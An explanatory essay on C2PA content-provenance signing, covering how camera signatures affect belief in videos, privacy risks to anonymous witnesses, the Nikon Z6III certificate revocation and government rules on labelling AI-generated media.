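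Half the participants should also learn that some of the people filming had phones that couldn't sign. If that restored belief in genuine videos more than in fakes, platforms could reduce the harm by adding a line of text. The researchers should vary the account too, showing the same unsigned clip from a police force in one feed and from a stranger in another. Viewers may believe the police force's clip without a signature because of its reputation, which a stranger doesn't have.

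Earlier designs supply parts of this study. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) asked people to act as moderators for an invented social network and judge whether speech clips were real. Each clip had an even chance of carrying a provenance label, whether or not the speech was genuine. This measures how much people trust a label, but it is a poor test of what they infer from a missing one, because a missing label carried no information. In this study, the labels would have to depend on whether the recording is genuine. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) proposes following a single file from its creation to a contested decision, removing the provenance record near the end, and checking whether the decision changes as the file's known history warrants. That method would suit editors and content moderators, who decide which witnesses' videos reach a wider audience.

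The experiment would need several thousand people, since some of the differences Feng and colleagues found were under a tenth of a point. It would still measure only a first reaction, while the expectation that critics fear would take years to form. Platforms could track that expectation as it formed by showing camera marks to a random half of their users and comparing how often each half shared, reported or disputed unsigned videos. Google and Meta have enough users to run such a test, and both sit on the committee that governs the standard.

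## Whether a witness can sign without being identified

Signing can endanger a witness if it reveals who she is. The Yemeni activists who switched off Tella's data collection feared this. C2PA says in an early version of its security guidance that a signer may be completely anonymous or be identified by a pseudonym, a device or an app. But a signed photograph can reveal its maker in other ways, any one of which would be enough.

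### What can give a signer away

A file identifies a witness most simply by including their name. The extension that attaches publishers' names to files also works for private individuals, and its specification, *Identity Assertion*, describes how someone proves control of a digital identity and binds it to a file. Anyone who has the file can read the name in its manifest, without hacking or a court order.

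Time and place can be nearly as revealing. In December 2012, *Vice* magazine published a photograph of John McAfee, the antivirus software pioneer, while he was hiding from the Belizean police. The phone had stored its coordinates in the file, and readers soon used them to work out that he was in Guatemala. Castellanos Rivadeneira's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* cites the episode as a precedent for an activist whose enemies find her through location data. A signed manifest would make her position worse in one respect, because she could no longer say that somebody had tampered with the coordinates.

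Certificates that contain no name can still link pictures. If a phone signs every photo with the same key, anyone can compare the public keys and see that one device made them all. One picture posted under the owner's real name then links the owner to every anonymous picture from the same phone. A government could gather the pictures itself, or buy the data from a company that indexes manifests.

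A certificate authority may be able to identify a signer even when the public cannot. C2PA's core signature uses a standard type of certificate called X.509, and Paquin (2026) points out in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it issued. If the authority also keeps customer accounts, it can link that certificate to a name, payment card or internet address. The police can demand those records with a court order, and a hacker or disloyal employee could steal them.

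Checking a picture can also leave a trace. The checking tool may have to fetch the manifest from an online store or ask the issuer whether the certificate is still valid. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, warns that the server may log who checked which picture, from where and when, and that the standard has no consent mechanism or opt-out for this. The signer leaves similar traces when her phone requests a timestamp or submits a manifest. If each certificate signs only one photo, any request about the certificate is tied to that photo. So if a witness checks her own picture an hour before publishing it, hers may be the only internet address logged before the picture became public.

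Sensor noise can identify a witness even when the picture has no manifest. The pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in how they respond to light, and InformaCam used this pattern to make its key. Since the mid-2000s, forensic examiners have estimated a camera's pattern by averaging the noise in a few dozen of its pictures, then tested whether a disputed picture contains it. They need either the phone, which police can seize, or a set of pictures known to come from it, which the owner may have posted herself. Resizing and heavy processing weaken the pattern, but removing the manifest does not affect it.

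### Yellow dots

Printer makers have secretly marked people's documents before. In the 1980s, governments worried that people would use new colour copiers to forge banknotes. To reassure them, Xerox and later other makers had their machines print a grid of tiny yellow dots across every page, too faint to see in ordinary light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one series of Xerox printers. The dots recorded the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number, which the maker could match to a customer.

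The dots worked just as well on leaked documents. In 2017 The Intercept, a news site, published a scan of a classified report by the US National Security Agency, and outsiders used the dots in the scan to work out which printer had produced the pages and when. The FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, but its affidavit relied on other evidence, chiefly emails between her work computer and the site, and a log showing that only six people had printed the document. So nobody has shown that the dots led to her arrest, although they would have pointed investigators to the right printer.

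Unlike printer tracking dots, C2PA manifests follow a public standard, and anyone can read them or strip them from a file. Device owners can usually turn signing off. The dots matter as a precedent mainly because their use went beyond the original purpose. Printer makers agreed to them to stop forgers, but nothing in the design limited them to that use.

### One certificate for each photograph

Google designed the Pixel 10's signing to remove two of these risks: reused certificates and account records. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that the phone uses each key and certificate for a single image, so a stranger comparing two Pixel photos finds two unrelated keys.

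Google relies on the phone's attestation rather than user accounts because accounts would create a record connecting people to their certificates. Its certificate authorities also have a policy of not logging internet addresses. A certificate request concerns only a key, so Google can certify the key without receiving the picture. The phone can make its own timestamps with a protected clock, so it doesn't have to contact a server when its owner takes a photo.

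Lynch and Hanna conclude that owners need not fear "that another person or Google" could link their images. For certificates, they are right about other people, because keys that the chip generated separately have nothing in common. Whether they are right about Google depends on Google's conduct. Paquin rates single-use certificates as unlinkable by people who check pictures but not by the issuer, which can recognise each one.

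Suppose a Pixel collects thirty certificates at once so that it has some ready when it is offline. If Google recorded which certificates it issued together, one photo posted under the owner's name would link the owner to any photos signed with the other twenty-nine. Google says it keeps no record of addresses that could link the certificates, so a court would have none to obtain. But a government with power over Google could order it to start keeping these records, and the phone's owner would not notice.

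### A negative that Apple develops

Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching the record after the phone has processed the picture, and for sometimes tying it to a device or a person. Apple's Reference Image works in two phases.

In the first, the phone makes what Apple calls a digital negative. Each sensor created its own key on the factory line and never releases the private half. When the owner switches to reference mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them. The phone's security chip signs a few values that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom. The phone also requests a signed time token from Apple's servers every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. The negative includes this token, so the photo must have been taken after the token was issued. After the shot, the phone gets a second token, which shows that the photo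 existed by then.

The negative stays on the phone until the owner decides to develop it. The phone then uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple built for its AI features and designed so that not even Apple can see the data on them. The servers check the signatures and turn the raw pixels into a viewable picture. A separate service adds the Apple signature that all reference images share, and viewers never see the sensor's signature.

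Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. One of his readers objected that Apple promises the opposite, and the reader was right about outside observers. But Apple's revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took which photo, so that Apple can cancel every image from a tampered sensor. Apple says that the service never has access to the pictures and that the public cannot see the record.

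That secret record could expose an anonymous photographer. An investigator could look up a published picture's identifier in it and learn which sensor took the picture. According to Gregory, Apple also has a factory record that pairs each sensor with a handset, and sales or account data could then identify the handset's buyer. Nothing suggests that Apple would do this willingly. But it has to be able to search the first record to revoke a sensor's images, so it cannot make that record unreadable to itself, and a court might order it to search.

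| | Pixel 10 | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| When the phone signs | Every photo from the built-in camera app, by default | Only in a mode the owner selects |
| What goes to the company | A public key and an attestation | The whole picture, on servers Apple says it cannot see into |
| What a viewer learns about the maker | She had a Pixel | She had an iPhone 18 Pro |
| What the company says it keeps | No internet addresses | A private record of photos and their sensors |
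| How the company could break anonymity | By logging requests for certificates | By searching its record |

Apple's users have to trust more components. Tsai's *Apple Reference Image* (2026) quotes the company's assurance that experts can examine the software that develops the negatives, which is a better check than a promise. Even so, InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to an anonymity guarantee that depends on Apple's cloud. Apple protects viewers' privacy better, because it puts lists of cancelled images on their devices so that they don't have to tell a server which photo they are looking at.

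Google's design also hides a signer in a bigger crowd. A Pixel signs every photo, so the signature doesn't reveal why someone took it, whereas a person who switched an iPhone to reference mode probably expected to have to prove something. The drawback of Google's restraint is that if a forger breaks into one Pixel, the company may be unable to find that phone's other photos.

A careless user of Apple's design can reveal more than she intends in two ways. If she shares the negative before developing it, the file may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if she had zoomed in, according to Apple support advice that another of Schneier's readers quoted. The developed reference image also shows what the sensor captured, so if she blurs a bystander's face in her ordinary photo, the face is still visible in the reference image.

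Both designs deal with certificates and records, and neither can remove the sensor's noise. A reference image may preserve more of that noise than an ordinary phone picture, because Apple processes it as little as possible. If so, an examiner with a few dozen of her reference images might link them without Apple's help.

### What reviewers expect to go wrong

Other companies that build on C2PA don't have to copy Google's precautions. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) reviews the standard for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. It found that products built on C2PA can automatically collect precise locations and details about creators, and that companies can connect commercial and government identity systems to it. It also found that users disagree about what the system is for. Some want creators' names attached permanently to protect their rights,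 while other creators don't want to be identified. The specifications allow redaction of some sensitive data and say participation should be optional, but Kaye and Dixon warn that products could override both. Their review did not cover the conformance programme, which had opened three months earlier. The programme has since given C2PA some control over products, though most of the questions applicants answer are about key security.

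WITNESS's 2026 report illustrates such worries with seven fictional scenarios. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), around thirty experts reviewed the report. It attributes harm to misuse by regulators, what it calls architectural capture, and badly built products. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells several of the scenarios and quotes two at length.

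In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that her distributors require. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

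In another case, a reporter exposes wrongdoing by officials. Her government has passed a law against disinformation that ties journalists' identities to their digital tools, and it uses the resulting records to find her. According to WITNESS, a state would not need to change the C2PA specifications to make journalists register before their work could carry verified credentials.

In a third story, a local news outlet hides its part in an investigation with a foreign organisation, but the provenance data reveals it. In another, provenance rules expose an anonymous maker of online videos who takes care to protect his identity. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) describes a scenario in which no witness is exposed, but a person cannot get a job verifying content because the government doubts their ideology. The harm is that the state chooses who does the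 checking, so people who distrust the state would have less reason to accept the result.

The hardest case for designers is a human rights group that records war crimes. It removes its staff's names from the files, but the signature still shows which software made them. In safer countries, the group publishes files signed with the same software under its own name. A hostile state that knows which organisations work in the area can compare the two sets and identify the group, because few other people there use that software.

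The filmmaker's case is easier to prevent than the war crimes group's. It would not happen if the software left names out by default, and a conformance programme could require that. Neither that rule nor single-use certificates would help the war crimes group, because every certificate still names the product. Readers need to know the product to judge the signature, so the proof has to include the detail that exposes the group.

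### A whistleblower's photograph

A packer at a medicines warehouse sees his supervisor sticking new expiry dates on old boxes and photographs it with his own Pixel 10. The company will say the photo is fake and will sack whoever took it. He wants to prove the photo is genuine without revealing his identity to anyone.

The witness has already avoided one mistake by using his own phone and its ordinary camera app. Paquin gives the example of a whistleblower who signs recordings with an identity issued by their employer. Single-use certificates would not protect the whistleblower, because the employer issues them and can recognise each one.

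Suppose he publishes the signed file as it is. The company learns that somebody took the picture with a Pixel at ten past three on a Tuesday. It employs 200 people, but only five, including him, were on that shift. If 3 per cent of people own a Pixel that signs, there is an 89 per cent chance that none of the other four does, and a manager who has noticed people's phones can then identify and sack him. If 60 per cent owned one, that chance would fall below 3 per cent. Wider use of signing therefore makes people who sign harder to identify, although it hurts those who don't.

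He could ask for some of the data to be removed. C2PA lets a later signer, such as a newspaper, delete certain statements from an earlier manifest, including the location. The original signature survives because it covers a hash of each statement, not the statement itself. Avid (2025), which makes editing software, recommends a short note for each deletion, for example "GPS removed to protect a source". It also warns that a thumbnail, or an older version found through a watermark, may still show what the newspaper removed.

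Nobody can check the signature without the certificate and the hash that binds the manifest to the picture, so both have to stay. If the newspaper removed the trusted timestamp, the company would have a harder time working out the shift, though it would still have the certificate's own dates. The manifest would also stop counting as valid once the certificate expired.

The picture itself could identify the packer, because it shows the supervisor from the end of the third packing bench, where only one person works. Cropping would hide the bench but also break the binding to the camera's signature. The newspaper can check the original before cropping it. The signature is most useful at this point, because it gives an editor who has never heard of the packer strong evidence that a camera took the picture. Readers get less evidence. If the newspaper keeps the packer's manifest as an ingredient,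 they see the phone and the time. If it follows IPTC's advice and strips the manifest, they have only the newspaper's word. The newspaper still has the original, and the company can ask a court to make it hand the file over.

Paquin suggests giving readers more through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Software would prove that nobody has changed the signed photograph's file, that the certificate was valid when the software processed it, and that a trusted authority issued the certificate. Readers would not see the certificate's serial number, public key or dates. The proof could also conceal which authority issued it, by showing only that the authority belongs to a trusted group. Not even Google could then match the published picture to a certificate it had issued. Paquin has built a prototype that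 starts from an ordinary C2PA signature, so it needs no new cameras. But current checking tools cannot read the result, and they would have to change before it helped the packer.

He would still need to crop the picture. Researchers at Stanford have a prototype, VerITAS, that uses related mathematics to prove that an edited image came from a signed original. Together, the two methods could let a reader confirm that a cropped, anonymous photograph came from a real camera. But they could not remove the sensor's noise pattern or stop a manager from recognising the view from the third bench.

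With an iPhone 18 Pro, his own phone could also identify him. After he develops the photo, according to Gregory, the negative moves to the deleted pictures and stays there for 30 days unless he restores it. Anyone who searches the phone during that time will find proof that he took the picture. If he erases the negative at once, he loses the best evidence that he was the photographer, which he may want if the company sues the newspaper and he decides to come forward.

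## Who can forge a signature and who can cancel one

People who think signing helps unknown witnesses and people who think it favours institutions both assume that a trusted signature is good evidence that a camera took the picture. A third group doubts this. They think signatures are too easy to abuse to deserve the authority that viewers, editors and judges may soon give them, and that the people best placed to abuse them already have power. If they are right, witnesses will gain less from signing than the human rights groups hoped, and institutions will be believed because of signatures that are weak evidence.

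### Five goals

The main technical evidence for this view is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the April 2026 study that advised against relying on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. Nine of its eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, one at the forensics firm Hacker Factor and one at the US National Security Agency. They built a formal model of C2PA's protocols to find out what an attacker could do unnoticed, and tested real products.

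C2PA makes only two security claims: an approved checking tool should detect changes to the manifest, and it should detect changes to the protected part of the file. The team added three goals that it thinks any such system needs. The camera and the checking tool should agree on the time of signing, approved tools with the same trust lists should agree, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable. The team concluded that the standard and the products built to it achieve none of the five.

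The specification undermines all of them by not requiring checking tools to look for revoked certificates. If a thief gets hold of a signing key, the issuer can revoke its certificate, but the thief can go on signing, and a tool that follows the rules can go on accepting the results. C2PA made the check optional to protect the privacy of people who check pictures. Tools that do check must ask about one certificate at a time, and the specification forbids issuers from publishing a list of all revoked certificates for tools to download. The team argues that such lists would protect privacy much better.

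Timestamps are another weakness. The camera's signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it. The team did this to a picture, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking site displayed the altered date without a warning. This can make an old picture pass as new, a form of deception that long predates AI.

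The team also inserted a false location in a file from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and ProofMode's checking tool displayed it without a warning. The phone leaves the satellite position outside the protected part of the file, which lets the owner delete it later. For some witnesses, the place matters more than anything else in the file. The judges at Kalehe could not travel to the graves, so a location that anyone could edit would have been no use to them.

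These tests show what a skilled person can do, but they don't measure how often anyone does it. The team's finding about revocation can be checked independently in Google's published checking code. Google's programmers note in its *ocsp verifier* that the tool is designed not to look up revocations online and records the step as skipped.

### Valid signatures on misleading files

An attacker often doesn't need to forge anything. In a re-signing attack, he strips out a file's manifest and attaches a new one with different statements, as Mallory does with his video of unrest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes this attack and a related one on the watermarks and fingerprints used to recover a lost manifest. In the related attack, someone crafts a file that matches the mark of a legitimate recording, so the file inherits that recording's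 history. The paper also cites joint guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that C2PA cannot stop legitimate signers from signing misleading statements.

The same trick also works against genuine recordings. In one version, described earlier, someone makes a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI tool. Young and colleagues explain that the tool's signature on the result is valid and its record accurate, but a checking site that reads only the tool's watermark labels the picture synthetic. In a variation, the attacker has an AI generator closely imitate the real picture, then uses a detector's correct finding that the imitation is synthetic to cast doubt on the original.

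If somebody did this to the bus stop video, the woman who filmed it would want a signed original with an early timestamp. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that it is fake. Without one, she could show the file on her phone, but strangers would have to take her word that it came first.

Their report is less encouraging about signatures made on devices. They place the highest confidence in media that software both creates and signs in a well-guarded data centre, which describes AI images well. A camera, however, has to be at the event, usually in its owner's hands, and the owner of most computers can alter any program on them. They find phones easier to protect because a phone can report whether someone has tampered with it. An ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence results unless its maker builds in secure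 hardware. Yet they also say people in dangerous places with poor connections will need offline signing.

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that Android phones, including Google's Pixels, could also put trusted camera signatures on pictures and video that no camera had taken. Buchanan argues that even if phone makers promptly fixed every published flaw, governments and mobile forensics companies could keep unpublished ones to themselves, and he considers them the last people who should be able to forge signatures.

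### What a signature is worth

How much this matters depends on how many fakes end up with signatures. Let *a* again be the share of genuine recordings that carry a trusted signature, and *f* the share of fakes that do. A trusted signature multiplies the odds that a recording is genuine by *a*/*f*. Suppose cameras sign half of all genuine recordings. If 0.1 per cent of fakes are signed, the factor is 0.5/0.001, or 500. If 5 per cent are signed, it is 0.5/0.05, or 10.

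Witnesses whom viewers already doubt have the most to gain from signing their videos, and they lose the most when forged signatures are common. If a viewer thinks a video is 50 per cent likely to be genuine, a signature raises that figure to 99.8 per cent when forged signatures are rare and 91 per cent when they are common. If the viewer starts at 1 per cent, a signature raises the figure to 83 per cent when forged signatures are rare, but only to 9 per cent when they are common.

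Wider adoption cannot make up for this. Signing all genuine recordings instead of half would only double the factor by which a signature multiplies the odds, whereas the rise in signed fakes cut it to a fiftieth. Unsigned recordings also recover little credibility. By the formula in an earlier section, a missing signature multiplies the odds by 0.50 when 0.1 per cent of fakes are signed and by 0.53 when 5 per cent are. The woman at the bus stop would lose almost as much credibility as before for lacking a signature, even though signatures had lost most of their value as evidence. This seems to me the critics' best argument, though it holds only if viewers still expect signatures after forgers have learned to make them.

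Nobody has measured *f*, and a single figure for it would mislead, because checking tools report every signer on the list as trusted but forgers don't attack all signers equally. Suppose two phone models each sign a quarter of genuine recordings. Forgers have compromised the first, whose signature appears on 4.99 per cent of fakes, while the second's appears on 0.01 per cent. Across both phones the factor is still 10, but a signature from the first phone multiplies the odds by 5 and one from the second by 2,500. A viewer who uses 10 for both gives the first phone's signature twice the weight it deserves and the second's 250 times too little. To weigh a signature correctly, he needs to know which product signed the file and what has gone wrong with that product.

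The rate also depends on who wants the fake. Nobody would risk exposing a secret flaw in a phone for a hoax about a shark in a flooded street, but a government might do so for a picture that could settle a dispute over whether its army had shot prisoners. So *f* can be tiny across all fakes but much higher among the few that matter most.

### When the signer is the suspect

The police clip of the arrest carries a trusted signature, made with approved software that the force runs. If the force signs everything it publishes, it would sign doctored clips as well as honest ones, so among the clips it releases, *a* and *f* are both 100 per cent and the factor is 1. The signature is very good evidence that the clip came from the police, but it doesn't help a viewer judge whether the police altered it.

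The same goes for any state that publishes its own footage. An army's signed video of an air strike is hard for the enemy to forge, which helps the army and editors who want to confirm they have the official version, but the signature doesn't make the army's account of its own conduct more reliable.

A signature made inside the body-worn camera, with a key the police could not reach, would be stronger evidence, because they would have to break the camera's security before they could fake footage. How much stronger depends on how easily the police, rather than an average hoaxer, could do that. States have money and technical staff, and mobile forensics companies sell mainly to police and other government agencies.

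Signing does constrain the police in one way, because they cannot easily deny releasing a clip that carries their signature. They could still have the certificate cancelled and say that someone stole the key.

### Nikon cancels its certificates

In August 2025 Nikon released software that made the Z6III its first product able to sign pictures. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work needs a high level of trust. On 4 September, eight days after the release, it confirmed a fault.

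The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the Nikon Z6 III would sign picture data it had not captured. He first obtained a valid signature for a picture taken with a second camera that had no certificate, and within weeks he had one for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw and noted that the signing feature was technically still in beta.

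Nikon suspended the service, but that only stopped more cameras from getting certificates. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that a camera that already had a certificate could go on signing as long as its owner kept it from synchronising with Nikon's cloud service. Later in September, Nikon told its registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

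Honest photographers also lost their proof, although their photographs were still genuine and they had done nothing wrong. Nikon could have cancelled only Horshack's certificate, but it had no obvious way to find out who else had used the flaw.

The revocation changed little for readers because the available checking tools did not look for revocations by default. The genuine photographs and the pug both continued to pass. When Horshack forced a tool to check, his images failed. He asked the developers of C2PA's free tool to make the check automatic, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which dates the revocation to November 2025, reports that more than six months later Adobe's Inspect tool still marked the signature on an AI image from the camera as valid. Verifieddit, another approved tool, marked it as invalid. Neither tool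 showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Two newspapers checking the same signed photograph from a Z6III could therefore get different results, and neither result would show that Nikon had made a mistake. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the label "invalid" lowered a real article's rating by more than a point on a five-point scale. Some Z6III owners may have been worse off than if they had never signed their photographs.

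### One picture, one camera or every camera

Nikon chose the least selective remedy available. To see the drawbacks of the alternatives, suppose that 100,000 people own a certain camera and each has signed 200 genuine pictures, but one of them has also signed ten fakes.

| What the maker cancels | Genuine pictures that lose their proof | Fakes that remain trusted | What the maker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
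| One image at a time | None | Any that nobody has noticed | The certificate on each fake |
| One camera | 200 | None from that camera | Which pictures came from it |
| The whole model | 20 million | None from that model | That the model has a flaw |

Google's single-use certificates on the Pixel allow the first kind of cancellation, and Apple's record of sensors allows the second. The second kind does the least damage relative to the number of fakes it catches, but it requires a record that could be used to identify an anonymous photographer. A maker without such a record has to either find fakes one by one or cancel every owner's signatures.

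C2PA's security guidance allows an issuer to soften the third option by limiting a revocation by time, so that pictures signed before a key was stolen remain valid. This would not have helped Nikon's customers, because the flaw had existed since the feature was launched and no date separated the safe pictures from the doubtful ones.

It also works only for pictures that have a trusted timestamp. C2PA (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, applies a similar rule when the coalition stops trusting an entire certificate authority. A picture with a trusted timestamp from before the cut-off stays trusted. If a picture has none, the tool uses the current date and the picture fails the check. A witness who filmed with no signal and never added a timestamp would lose her proof because of a dispute between C2PA and a company she had never heard of.

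Signatures can also lapse without anyone deciding to cancel them. In a pilot scheme, Arizona's Secretary of State published a signed image that passed the checks in January 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that the image failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

### Who decides, and who is told

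Nikon made the decision itself, as the company running the service. In C2PA's wider system, certificate authorities revoke certificates, and the coalition can withdraw its trust from an authority. According to ToIP's *2025-07-09 GATF Meeting Notes* (2025), which record a talk on the conformance programme, C2PA has standard legal agreements for certificate authorities, makers of signing products and makers of checking tools. Photographers sign none of these. If a company wrongly cancels a photographer's certificate, she can complain to her camera maker, but she has no contract with C2PA, which sets the rules.

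C2PA says its programme also holds checking tools accountable, but the Maryland team found that the programme set no security requirements for these tools. This explains how two approved tools could disagree about the same file and how a revocation could fail to reach readers.

Nikon could at least email its customers, because they had registered. Google does not link Pixel certificates to accounts, so it has no address to write to if it cancels the certificate on someone's photograph. The photographer might find out only when an editor told her that the picture had failed verification. To contest the decision, she would probably have to identify herself, which an anonymous witness cannot safely do.

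### Cancellation by order

A government could probably compel a cancellation, because the American companies that issue C2PA certificates have to obey American courts and sanctions. After the United States and its allies imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, certificate authorities cancelled the certificates of some Russian banks' websites. Nikon's case involved no government pressure, but it showed that a company can decide on its own to withdraw the proof from many genuine pictures.

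Single-use certificates best protect honest owners from someone else's forgery, but they would also make censorship easiest. A state that wanted to discredit one photograph could find its certificate in the published file and order it cancelled without knowing who took the picture. Only that photograph would fail verification, so no other owner would have a reason to protest. Cancelling the certificate for an entire camera model over one embarrassing picture would anger thousands of customers and reach the newspapers.

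The weakness in revocation checking gives some accidental protection against forced cancellations. C2PA recommends that signing software check whether its certificate is still valid when it signs, and store the result in the file with a timestamp. A tool that reads only the stored result would ignore a cancellation that a government forced a year later. It would also ignore one that a maker issued because the picture was a fake, so weak checking is a poor substitute for rules about who may cancel a certificate and why.

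Published revocation lists would be a better safeguard. The Maryland team wants them for privacy, but they would also let outsiders see which certificates issuers were cancelling. A newsroom with pictures of a banned demonstration could check their certificates against the list and notice if several had been cancelled in one week. A short public reason for each cancellation would also help, because viewers should judge a picture differently if a court ordered the cancellation than if the owner tampered with the device.

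### What the defenders answer

Defenders of signing accept that any single protection will sometimes fail, so they propose using several at once. Young and colleagues want a signed manifest combined with an invisible watermark that leads back to a stored copy. They examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that 20 justified high confidence. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* adds that manifests and watermarks are most useful together when the watermark reconnects a file to its fuller record instead of repeating the same claim. If a picture carries both a camera's signature and an AI generator's watermark, the conflict gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

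Layers help most against threats that arise after signing. The 60 combinations assume that a secure online service created and signed the file, so they are less informative about a compromised phone, which could sign a fake and give it fully consistent records. A forger with his own good AI generator can also leave out the watermark.

Signing in the sensor, as Apple does, addresses the problem of a compromised phone more directly, because the proof no longer depends only on the phone's software. Before Apple's launch, Buchanan expected that the company's control over its own hardware would give it a significant advantage and lead forgers to photograph screens instead. InfoQ reports that developers also raised the problem of photographed screens after the launch. Sony's cameras can already check whether the subject was a real, three-dimensional scene. Together, these measures would make forgery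 far more trouble than an ordinary hoaxer would take, which is enough for most pictures.

The third reply is that companies fix flaws once they know about them, but they can't patch a flaw that a government or a forensics company is keeping to itself. Google and C2PA adopted some of the Maryland team's suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns. Nikon acted quickly on a flaw that a member of the public had reported, but a quick response can leave honest users without a signing service for a long time. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, that the service was still off.

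## What governments require and what they control

Besides ordering the cancellation of a single certificate, a government can make AI companies mark what their systems produce, make manufacturers build signing into cameras, or decide which signers a checking tool trusts. As calculated earlier, marks on fakes make the unmarked video from the woman at the bus stop more believable, while signatures on other people's recordings make it less believable. A government that controlled the list of trusted signers could decide whether checking tools accepted a signature from her phone.

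California, the European Union, China and India all had rules on AI output in force by December 2026. Of the four, only California had also passed a law about cameras. None of these laws sets up a government list of trusted camera signers.

| Law | In force | Who has duties | Penalty | Where someone wrongly flagged can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for AI companies, 1 January 2027 for large platforms, 1 January 2028 for camera makers | AI companies, large platforms, camera and phone makers | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation | The platform, or a public lawyer who may choose to sue |
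| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI companies and professional users of AI | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | A national authority, or the platform's appeal process if it hides the post |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, app stores, platforms and users | Left to other laws | The platform's complaints channel |
| India's amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | Online platforms and AI services | Loss of legal protection for what users post | The platform's grievance officer, then a committee the government appoints |

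### Marks on AI output

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply AI image, sound or video generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A code of practice on how to comply is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Article 50 does not apply to a person filming the street with an ordinary camera. The Act also exempts AI tools that only help with standard editing, so a phone that brightens a dark video shouldn't have to mark it as AI.

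Article 50's duties to mark AI output and disclose deepfakes don't apply where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A police force would have trouble relying on this exception if it altered a clip for a press release, but might succeed if it altered one for an investigation. That unmarked clip could reach the public later.

California's first duties began at the same time as Europe's. State Senator Josh Becker had worked with EU lawmakers on the rules, according to Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026). The act at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. A further law, SB 1000, removed that limit on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The hidden mark must include the company, the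 system, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the file. Cropping, sharpening, colour changes and removing background noise don't require a mark, according to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026). That helps honest photographers who use AI for small repairs, but repainting a patch of sky would still require one.

China's measures bind platforms and users as well as AI companies. Under the measures, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) translates in full, AI services must put a visible or audible notice on certain kinds of output. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata stating what the content is, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, regulators issued separate rules for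 composing the providers' codes. They also issued a technical standard, GB 45438-2025, which OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes as the country's first mandatory national standard on AI. It specifies details down to the size of the label on an image.

A user in China may ask for output without the visible notice. The service may agree after warning the user that they are now responsible for labeling it, but it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

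India published amendments to its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026. Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) reports that companies got ten days to comply. Services that let people make synthetic media must label it and attach a permanent identifier, where that is technically feasible. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether a file is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the file if it is. A platform that knowingly fails to act can lose its usual protection from legal liability for its users' posts.

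### A genuine video with the wrong label

These rules are about fakes, but they also affect genuine recordings because platforms have to look for unmarked fakes. Chinese platforms must check the metadata of every file. If it contains an AI label, they tell viewers that the content is synthetic. If it doesn't, but the user says the content is AI, they call it possibly synthetic. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects "traces" of AI, it must warn viewers that the content is suspected to be synthetic.

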